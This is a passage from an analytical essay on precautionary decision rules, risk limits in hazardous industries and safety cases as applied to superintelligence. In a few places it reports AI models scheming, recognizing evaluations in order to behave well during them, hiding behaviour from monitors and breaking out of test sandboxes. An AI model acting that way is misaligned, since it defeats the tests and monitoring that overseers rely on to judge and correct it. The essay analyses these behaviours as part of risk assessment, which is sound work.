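The simplest way to give bad outcomes more weight is the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option is worth 7 in favourable circumstances and 6 otherwise, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5. If favourable circumstances are 99 percent likely, the first option is worth about 7 on average and the second about 15, so following the rule sacrifices about 8 units on average to avoid being 1 unit worse off in an unlikely case.

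In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, proposed to use maximin only when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
2. People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

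Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks the rule also fits climate change, where in his view people mostly dispute whether its conditions hold.

Superintelligence seems to meet the first condition easily, since estimates of the danger range from Ball's 0.01 percent to Yampolskiy's more than 99 percent. The maximin rule is useful only to people who think it is unjustified to be confident either that the risk is very high or that it is negligible.

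The third condition is also easy to meet, since an existential catastrophe is unacceptable if anything is. Whether the danger is realistic is more contentious. A defender has to explain how a superintelligence could overpower humanity and why nobody could recover. LeCun doubts that this could happen.

The first condition is also in some tension with the fourth. Calling an outcome realistic implies something about how likely it is, but under the first condition nobody knows how likely it is. The two are compatible if people know only a little about the likelihood. A doctor may have no idea whether a lump has a 2 percent or a 40 percent chance of being cancer and still be sure that it needs a biopsy. David Resnik, whose own principle covers only plausible threats, reads the requirement differently. He allows that a threat can be plausible because it fits accepted science, even if it will almost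 certainly never happen. Far more dangers would qualify on that reading, including some that nobody expects.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Yampolskiy could say that specialized AI systems would provide most of what people want, so a superintelligence would add little, but someone with a disease that only a superintelligence could cure would disagree. The condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, but forgoing superintelligence doesn't. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might still destroy the world, or another developer might build one anyway. If both options could realistically end in extinction, their worst cases are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

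A defender of maximin can answer that extinction is more likely with a superintelligence than without one. That may well be true, and people can sometimes tell which of two dangers is more likely without estimating the probability of either. But the argument then depends on a judgement of likelihood, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner more directly, by denying that his rule captures what people find sensible in the standard cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together capture this better, and that such practices can't be ranked from weak to strong. If that is right, superintelligence could fail one of Gardiner's conditions and still call for another kind of precaution. For example, a captain in fog can slow down, post a lookout or drop anchor without working out the worst thing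 that could happen.

People can also give bad outcomes extra weight without looking only at the worst one. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so. The first is that the probabilities are unclear, so someone who puts the chance of disaster between 1 and 10 percent might act as if it were 10. Better evidence would weaken this reason. The second is that a person may care more about how badly things could go, even when the probabilities are known.

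A numerical example shows how much difference that second attitude makes. Suppose that a project has a 95 percent chance of gaining 100 units and a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000. Its expected value is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

One way to be more cautious is to start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, here 1,100 units, multiplied by the square of its probability:

−1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100 = −7.25

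The cautious person rejects a project that an expected-value calculation would approve. They would accept it only if the chance of disaster were below about 4.7 percent, roughly half the 9.1 percent or so that the expected-value calculation allows. They would demand near-certain safety only if the possible loss were much larger or their attitude to risk were much more extreme.

### Ruin as a loss without limit

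*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) applies a stricter standard to actions that risk ruin. Its standard example of ruin is a gambler who loses everything and can't return to the table. The paper accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis when harm stays local. If harm could spread and destroy a whole system, it requires near-certainty of safety and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action.

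Like the case for complete safety, the argument for precaution rests partly on the claim that small risks add up. Another part of the argument is that a chance of ruin that seems reasonable once will seem just as reasonable the next time, so people will keep taking it. This second point doesn't apply to people who decide in advance how much total risk they will accept and stop when they reach it.

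Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad. They measure harm by its duration as well as its severity, so a loss that continues for ever has no limit, whereas they call gains "necessarily finite". But by the same measure, a gain can also last for ever, as it would if people deflected an asteroid that would have killed everyone.

Their numbers don't fit the claim of infinite loss either. They consider some natural risks to be practically zero, and they write that a rise in the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ would not be very worrying. If ruin were infinitely bad, a chance of 10⁻³⁰ would be intolerable, so they evidently accept an extremely small risk of ruin.

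The paper's test for when ordinary analysis fails is more useful, and it depends on whether harm could spread. In some areas, no single event adds much to the total. For example, one day can't account for nearly all of a year's heart attacks. In others, such as pandemics and financial crises, one event can be worse than all the rest combined, so a long calm period is weak evidence of safety. Taleb and colleagues exempt small-scale nuclear power from their principle because its accidents are local and well studied. They apply it to genetically modified crops because the plants can cross-breed with wild ones and farmers grow a few varieties over enormous areas.

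A superintelligence would pass this test more clearly than a genetically modified crop does, because it could copy itself between computers, it would have no long safety record, and a single failure might affect everyone. But the test is very easy to pass if "could spread" means only that nobody has ruled out spread. Taleb and colleagues say that analysts can identify such risks without knowing the specific harm, and they mock the idea that a critic of modified crops needs to be a biologist. Yet they exempt vaccines, which doctors give to most of humanity, because they see no systemic risk there. That judgment seems to require some knowledge of biology.

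They add that doubts about scientific models are a reason for more caution. If forecasts are less reliable than people thought, outcomes could be further from the forecast in either direction, and a good surprise can't compensate for ruin. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects warnings about AI merely because forecasting is hard, but not to someone who has evidence that the feared abilities will never appear, since that evidence lowers the chance of ruin.

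### Betting everything

The writer Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2023 using a betting rule from the 1950s. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, had worked out what share of their money gamblers should stake on a favourable bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. The share is always less than all of their money unless they are certain to win.

Suppose a bet doubles the stake nine times in ten and loses it otherwise. A gambler who stakes everything each round multiplies her expected wealth by 1.8 each time, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Under Kelly's rule, she would stake 80 percent of her wealth each round.

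| Rounds | Average wealth, staking everything | Chance of not being broke | Median wealth, staking 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $357 | 35% | $40 |
| 20 | $127,000 | 12% | $1,600 |
| 50 | $5.8 trillion | 0.5% | $98 million |

The average in the second column grows without limit while the chance of ruin approaches one. After 50 rounds, the average is $5.8 trillion because about one gambler in 194 has won every time and owns more than a quadrillion dollars, while the rest have nothing.

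Alexander considers technology in general a great bet. Some of the fuels, refrigerants and medicines people invented did serious harm, but people are far better off than if they had never tried. He argues, however, that nobody should stake everything even on a great bet, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

The example shows why a high average can be a poor guide, including for the risk limits that physicists discussed. Kent multiplied probabilities by numbers of lives to show that a tiny risk could still be too large. By the same calculation, a 10 percent risk of extinction would be acceptable if success doubled the number of future lives, and it would be acceptable again after each success. People who find that reckless have a reason to care about survival as well as the average.

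Kelly's rule can't establish how bad extinction would be. Maximizing long-run growth amounts to maximizing the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The rule therefore assumes that going broke is infinitely bad, so using it to argue that extinction is infinitely bad is circular. An infinite loss also makes it impossible to rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin, because each has an expected value of minus infinity.

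Under Kelly's rule, a gambler who can stake part of her money should keep betting, and her stakes grow if she wins. The equivalent for AI would be to build somewhat more capable systems, see how they behave, and continue if the results are good. LeCun recommends something close to this. The approach works only while each failure destroys only part of what people have, so even on Kelly's terms the first critical try is a different kind of bet, because failure could destroy everything.

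### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, explained how irreversibility can justify delay even when no possible loss is infinite. Arrow and Fisher considered a wilderness that someone wants to develop. If people preserve it, they can still build on it later if they find that it has little value, but if they build on it and then find that it was precious, they can't get it back. Preserving it therefore has an extra value, now usually called option value or quasi-option value, even for people who don't mind risk. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as the three ingredients of this value.

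The project with a 95 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 shows how much the third ingredient matters. Suppose waiting means losing a tenth of the gain.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, find out whether the project is dangerous, and act only if it is safe | 0.95 × 90 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and act anyway | 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 35.5 |

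Waiting is worth 40.5 units more than acting now if it reveals whether the project is dangerous, and 9.5 units less if it reveals nothing. In reality, people would learn something in between. If a test detects a dangerous project with probability d and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50d units, which is more than acting now is worth when d is above 19 percent.

A test doesn't have to be very good to justify a delay, but it does have to work on dangerous systems. If a dangerous model would recognize the test nine times in ten and behave well, d is only 10 percent and the delay isn't worthwhile. How much people learn during a delay also depends on what it stops. A pause on all research on existing models could teach people little, while a pause only on the step to more powerful systems would leave plenty to study.

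Irreversibility justifies the first delay in this example, but the same arithmetic shows when to stop waiting. Suppose the test finds 90 percent of dangerous projects and this one passes. The chance that it is dangerous falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. Another such delay would lose about 10 units, and even a perfect test could prevent an expected loss of only about 5, so it is better to go ahead without being certain that the project is safe.

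A loss of 1,000 is far too small to represent extinction. If the loss were a million, further delays would be worthwhile until the remaining risk fell to about one in 100,000, and a still larger loss would justify waiting longer. For any finite loss, another delay eventually costs more than it could save. That point comes sooner if people stop learning, and anyone who wants to wait beyond it needs a reason other than option value.

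Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD notes that both the benefits of a policy and the spending it requires may be impossible to recover, as when a country builds a fishing fleet that has no other use. If a cure is delayed, the deaths of people who needed it are also permanent. The case for waiting is that governments could repeal a ban on superintelligence, but no one could reverse an extinction.

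### Precautions that carry their own dangers

A strong precautionary principle can condemn both action and inaction. Manson showed this for what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy for any activity that could possibly cause a catastrophe. The remedy might also cause a catastrophe, so the principle can condemn it too. Turner and Hartzell compare this to a reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God to avoid any chance of eternal punishment. The reply is that a different God might punish those who believe for that reason.

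Enforcing a ban on superintelligence could plausibly cause a catastrophe too. Governments might have to inspect every large data centre in the world, and might threaten to bomb those of a country that refused. This could lead to war between two nuclear powers. If the possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid something, then both superintelligence and the ban are forbidden.

Defenders of the precautionary principle can avoid this problem by requiring evidence, as Gardiner does, so that only realistic dangers count. Turner and Hartzell object that if the principle requires too much evidence, it no longer applies in the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. They suspect that every attempt to make it more precise will make it less plausible. The dilemma may be less severe for superintelligence than they suggest, because a regulator could require more than a bare possibility but much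 less than proof, such as a worked-out mechanism and some experimental signs of it. But the regulator would have to apply the same standard to the danger of a war over data centres, and then compare two realistic dangers.

Taleb and colleagues prefer precautions that remove something to precautions that add something, because new interventions have side effects that nobody foresees. They dismiss the argument that genetically modified crops would prevent famine, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. By the same reasoning, someone worried about nuclear war should reduce the number of warheads before building a superintelligence to keep the peace. This advice is sensible when people can remove the original danger directly, but it helps less with dangers they can't remove, such as supervolcanoes. An international inspection agency with the power to bomb data centres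 would also be a new intervention.

An example by Sven Ove Hansson, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why cautious people can disagree about such cases. A lake seems to be dying, and people can add a chemical or leave it alone. Scientists have three theories: the chemical will save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or the lake will die anyway. The lake's death would do 12 units of harm, and the chemical would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water.

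Maximin selects doing nothing, because the most people can then lose is 12, compared with 17 if they add the chemical and the lake dies anyway. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that people could have achieved had they known which theory was right. Leaving the lake alone could fall short by 7, if the chemical would have saved it, while adding the chemical can fall short by at most 5, so this rule selects the chemical. Hansson thinks that only maximin's choice counts as precaution. Defenders of minimax regret value it because it takes missed benefits into account.

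Someone who thinks humanity is already in serious danger sees humanity as the dying lake and superintelligence as the chemical. Declining to build superintelligence is then also a gamble. This is a good objection to calling refusal the safe option without examining it, but refusing may still be a much better gamble than building. That depends on how likely humanity is to survive without a superintelligence, and on whether one built later, with more knowledge, would help just as much.

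Competition can make refusal riskier. Return to the project in which waiting is worth 85.5 and acting now is worth 45, and suppose that a careless rival might go first during the delay, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. The rival's version is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

If acting now would prevent a rival from going first, waiting is better only while the chance of the rival doing so is below about 20 percent. A developer who expects to lose the race can therefore use precaution to justify hurrying. Several developers could reason this way at once, each believing that the others are the careless ones, even though all of them would be better off if they agreed to wait.

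### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Suppose an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill 10³⁰ people by magic if you refuse. You put the chance that he can do it at one in 10²⁰. The expected number of deaths is then ten billion, more than the number of people alive, so a person who went only by that number would hand over the wallet. This is Pascal's mugging, the abuse of probabilities that Price acknowledged.

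Taleb and colleagues discuss a milder version, the complaint that their principle would require precautions against the Loch Ness monster. They answer that the monster could harm only people at Loch Ness, so it poses no risk of ruin. That is true of this monster, but an imaginary one that could swallow the Earth would count as a risk of ruin under any test based only on how far the harm could spread. People can dismiss that one only by saying it is too unlikely to matter.

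Defenders of caution about AI can say this without weakening their case much, for the reason Price gave. Someone who worries about a 10 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of extinction is no more the victim of a Pascal's mugging than someone who buys fire insurance.

The objection has more force against the demand for near-certainty. Suppose developers had good evidence that the risk was only one in ten billion. With Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the expected loss would still be ten million lives, and someone who looked only at that number would refuse to go ahead. The argument would then depend on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, as the mugger's does. A small chance supported by engineering evidence deserves more attention than one a stranger made up, but tiny chances of enormous benefit should be treated the same way.

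A defender could give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority and so refuse to weigh the benefit. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precautionary principles, once stated precisely, are incoherent as decision rules. *General Cautions about Precaution* (Stewart 2021) describes his argument as being that the versions he examined conflict with other supposed norms of rational choice. One could reject those norms instead, but absolute priority would still forbid a cure for every disease if the cure raised the chance of extinction by one in 10³⁰.

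One way to avoid Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines the decision, is to ignore any chance below a certain size. The cut-off would have to apply to the total risk from all systems over time, because otherwise people could divide a large danger into many small ones that each fall below it. Anyone who adopts such a cut-off has accepted a risk limit and has to say what it is.

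## How hazardous industries accept risk without certainty

Regulators of dangerous industries have stated risk limits above zero for decades. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell in eastern England, recommended that Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), in which it wrote that there is no such thing as "nil risk", since even people who stay at home might die in a house fire. HSE also distinguished accepting a risk, which means taking it more or less as it is, from tolerating it, which means living with it for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible.

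The case for treating AI the same way starts with consistency. People fly, cook with gas and live downstream of dams, although nobody has shown that any of these is certain to be safe. A ban on every technology that might kill people would have included electricity, and would have made people less safe. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), electricity gives each person in Britain roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death each year, but it saves many more lives by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines.

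A demand for certainty also gives engineers no reason to improve anything, because a machine that fails every year and one that fails every million years are both unacceptable. A regulator that sets a maximum failure rate can reject the first machine, license the second and still ask for a better one. These limits can be strict, with some targets in aviation and nuclear power as low as one in a billion.

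### Targets of one in a billion

Aviation's best-known safety figure is 10⁻⁹, or one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers cannot establish this rate through test flights, and engineers have to argue from the design that failures will be that rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the figure a "design-assurance target".

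The regulators' guidance derives the figure from past accidents. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than this. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure and divided the total equally among them:

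10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The target therefore applies to each way of failing, not to the whole aircraft. An airliner that only just met it for all hundred would average one catastrophic system failure every ten million hours.

To argue that a design meets the target, engineers estimate how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. If three independent hydraulic systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. This method works much less well for software. Software fails when it meets a situation that its designers got wrong, rather than from wear, and every copy contains the same mistake. Separately written versions help less than one might hope. HSE's nuclear document mentions experiments in which designers who worked independently on the same problem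 sometimes made similar mistakes.

Certifiers of flight software have relied heavily on how carefully its makers wrote and checked it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the software specialists Littlewood and Strigini recall their 1990 description of this approach: the rules demand a very low probability of failure, nobody can prove that a system achieves it, and so certifiers settle for some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this description a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini would rather set a less stringent requirement, at least for a system's early years, and let society decide openly whether to accept the risk.

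Nuclear engineers state some reliability targets as failures per demand. A reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down when something goes wrong, so engineers set a limit on the chance that it fails to do so. Littlewood and Strigini give the requirement for Sizewell B, the station that Layfield examined, as no more than 10⁻⁷ failures per demand. For the EPR, a later design proposed for Britain, it was 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter. If each system had to act once a year, these limits would allow an average of one failure in ten million years at Sizewell B and one in a billion years for the EPR.

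Both figures are requirements, like aviation's, and whether anyone can verify that a system meets them is a separate question. The systems they cover can also be simple. A nuclear protection system could in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, whereas a large AI model contains billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

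British law doesn't require companies to eliminate risk. They must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE applies the principle in roughly four steps:

1. Ask whether the risk is so great, or the outcome so unacceptable, that nobody should run it at all.
2. Ask whether the risk is so small that it needs no further precautions.
3. If the risk lies between these extremes, keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
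4. Review the decision periodically, because new knowledge or techniques may make further reductions practicable.

HSE published guideline figures for the boundaries.

| Event | Yearly probability | Meaning of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
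| Death of any individual | 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below this |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Unacceptable above this |

Most industries do far better than the upper limits. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work. The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more is based on the risk from a group of industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the risk to people living nearby just tolerable.

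To illustrate the third step, suppose a chemical works exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death each year. Over 25 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.5, and a new safety valve would halve it. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, which makes the valve worth £250,000. If the valve cost £600,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company would have to buy it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the regulator drew that line at, for example, three times the benefit, the company would have to spend up to £750,000, so it would have to buy this valve but could decline one that cost £5 million. HSE expects companies to spend more relative to the benefit as a risk gets closer to the upper limit.

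Regulators don't judge risk by statistics alone. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license companies that offer such activities. Few people had died doing them before, but the public expected a very high standard of care from people in charge of children.

### Safety cases, from reactors to AI models

The operator of a hazardous plant has to argue that the plant is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal use of safety cases in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965. As HSE describes the system, an operator needs a licence before it can start building, and its safety case has to satisfy the nuclear inspectors. Each reactor shuts down periodically for inspection and can't restart without the inspectors' consent. An old reactor eventually closes if its operator can't justify keeping it running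 under newer standards.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed the same method for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer would have to show that a system is "safe enough" in a particular setting, a standard that allows some risk to remain.

Feakins and his co-authors sketch such an argument. Its main claim is that the model will not lead to a catastrophe. Under this claim, the argument addresses two dangers: that the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and that it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each danger, it lists the measures the developer took during training, at release and afterwards, and then the evidence that they work. In one experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced the rate at which a model schemed from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A named person then has to accept the residual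 risk or reduce it further.

They also think most AI safety cases use the name but not the method of traditional ones. A traditional safety case begins with the first design and continues until engineers dismantle the system. For AI, developers mostly argue, just before release, that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong with it. Airliners, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the prototypes didn't crash.

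This criticism is fair but hard to act on. An aircraft designer can calculate the effect of a thicker wing spar, but AI developers often can't predict the effect of a change in training. Their design decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety, and developers rely on tests partly because they have little other evidence.

A safety case also needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found no such standard for frontier AI. They examined a small part of an argument that a model couldn't give serious help to hackers. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To have 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A complete safety case would have many more components. Independent arguments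 for the same claim could make the task easier, because the claim could still be supported if one of them failed.

### What AI companies and the US government require

OpenAI has adopted the language of safety cases most openly. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before public release. This partly answers the complaint that AI safety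 cases cover only the finished product.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets no maximum probability for the risks it accepts. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses almost the same number of deaths but limits such accidents to one in 5,000 years. OpenAI instead sorts models into tiers by what they can do, adds safety margins and makes an overall judgement. When it can't rule out that a model has reached a higher tier, it may treat the model as though it has. The highest tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide its behaviour from those monitoring it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

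Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses its conclusions in words. Two of its linked claims are that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. These words alone could describe very different risks. If "very unlikely" meant 2 percent and "somewhat likely" meant 60 percent, the two claims together would leave a risk of at most 0.8 percent. If they meant 0.1 percent and 80 percent, the risk would be at most 0.02 percent, forty times lower.

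Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that the company had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. In November Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 the same rating, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. That model often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less favourable rating, but readers can't tell from the words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

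Outside scrutiny of these judgements is also weaker than in the nuclear industry. A British nuclear inspector can examine the plant itself and refuse to let it run. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked part of the August report. They say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers kept their conclusions.

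Anthropic has proposed that the government test AI models in a system modelled on the US aviation regulator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute reviewed a proposal by OpenAI and found that the company had worked out the legal structure far more fully than the risk thresholds, measurement methods or assessment bodies.

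The US government has so far obtained voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet known whether they will include a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe.

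### Where the comparison with other industries fails

Hazardous industries deal with losses that society can survive. The worst accident in post-war Western Europe that HSE cited in its nuclear document was the 1963 overtopping of a dam in northern Italy, which killed more than 2,000 people. Human extinction would kill about four million times as many.

Society also learned from its accidents. Aviation regulators could arrive at one in a billion only because they had counted crashes, and ministers could judge Canvey Island because people had lived beside the plants for years. There is no such record for superintelligence. AI developers can count smaller failures, but they would need a reason to think they can use these to estimate how often the worst kind will occur. Navaie treats aviation's figure as an analogy rather than a target for AI because there are no accident statistics for AI,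 nobody has a full list of the ways it could fail, and the systems keep changing.

HSE's approach also depends on consent. The agency wrote that the final judgement about a risk belongs to the people who have to bear it, and in Britain they can express that judgement through public inquiries and Parliament. No institution represents everyone who would bear the risk from a superintelligence.

Defenders of tolerable risk can accept all of this and still reject the demand for certainty. They reply that the required effort can rise with the stakes without becoming infinite. HSE already asks for stricter measures when harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. Navaie proposes that the standard of evidence for a safety claim should rise as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse, but he doesn't fix a probability. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a developer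 when to stop gathering evidence. It could lead back to the demand for certainty, because he also says that nobody may dismiss a seemingly negligible risk without justification.

A risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there were even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They propose ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as the remedy, since it would let a developer proceed once the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

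ALARP can't solve the problem of infinity by itself. Let L be the loss, let Δp be the amount by which a safeguard would lower its probability, and let k be the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The developer has to buy the safeguard if its cost is no more than

k × Δp × L

If the loss L is infinite, this limit is infinite too. Under ALARP, the developer then has to buy every safeguard that lowers the risk at all, whatever its price.

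The defenders' reply works if the loss is given a finite value. At HSE's £1 million per death prevented, the lives of eight billion people are worth £8 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £8 million, and if k were 10, the developer would have to pay up to £80 million for it. For a reduction of one in a million, the limit would be £80 billion. These obligations are very demanding but finite. Counting Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives raises the value of the one-in-a-billion reduction to £100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. No developer could pay that, so anyone who applies ALARP to extinction has to decide how much future generations count.

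A risk can remain intolerable even when reducing it further would cost too much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) refuses an activity above its upper limit whatever the benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. HSE's limits give very different results when applied to extinction. Since extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying that way equals the risk of extinction. Under the limit for individual members of the public, a yearly chance of extinction just below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable, although it amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths a year. The limit for accidents that kill 50 people gives a much stricter result. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths is one in 800 billion per year. This is only an illustration, because HSE meant that limit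 for industrial sites.

A 10 percent risk of extinction, spread over a century, would be about ten times the more lenient of these limits. Ball's improvised estimate, about one in a million per year, is on the boundary of what HSE considers broadly acceptable for an individual, but it is 800,000 times the stricter limit. A regulator who followed HSE's approach could therefore forbid a superintelligence without requiring certainty.

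HSE believes that society considers some consequences too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood", which gives some support to people who want certainty. It gives no example in that passage, but human extinction is an obvious candidate. But HSE also accepts that people may tolerate different risks in peace and in war, as Compton seems to have done with the atomic bomb. An AI developer who expects a reckless rival to build superintelligence first might claim a similar exception. Under HSE's approach, the developer would need to give exceptional reasons for going ahead, and being in a race wouldn't be enough unless going first made everyone safer.

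## Whether a near-zero chance of catastrophe can be demonstrated

A risk limit for superintelligence does little good unless developers can show that their systems meet it. Computer scientists faced the same problem when aircraft makers began to trust software with functions that were supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if engineers achieved such reliability, they would not know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, reached nearly the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

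Both papers are about mistakes in design. An engineer can guard against such mistakes in a bridge by making a beam thicker than necessary. Software has no equivalent of extra thickness, because a slightly different input can produce a completely different output.

### Why the last faults take longest to find

The obvious way to make software reliable is to run it until it fails, fix the fault and repeat. Littlewood and Strigini tracked this process in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the program had run for 6,380 units of time and was expected to run for about 289 more before failing again. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the expected time to the next failure was 1,054. Total testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure had less than quadrupled.

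Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and removing one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli assumed that this rapid improvement would continue, and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The last bug alone would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

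A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The problem is more severe for AI because developers usually repair a model by training it further, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault and so make earlier test results less reliable.

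### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that a system passes n independent tests without a single failure. If its chance of failing each test is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we can ask when a perfect record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

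p ≈ 3 / n

Three hundred passes therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The same rule works for hours of running. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent makes the test only 2.3 times as long. The test is so long almost entirely because the target failure rate is so low.

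Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask how long a system that has worked so far will go on working. For an observer with no prior opinion about its reliability, they derived a simple answer. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 good hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million.

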